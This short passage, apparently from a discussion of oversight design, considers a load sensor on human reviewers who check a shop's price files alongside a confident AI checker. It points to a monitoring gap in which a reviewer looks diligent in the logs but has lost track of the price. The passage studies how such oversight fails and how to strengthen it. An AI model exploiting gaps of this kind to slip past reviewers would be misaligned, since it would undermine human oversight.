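A load sensor might still help in one kind of case, where a reviewer opens all three of the shop's files and reads them slowly but loses track of the price. That reviewer looks diligent in the log. If the AI checker is also confident, the reviewer's load might be the only sign of the problem. The sensor could detect that load only if the reviewer is still trying to follow the price when the reading is taken.
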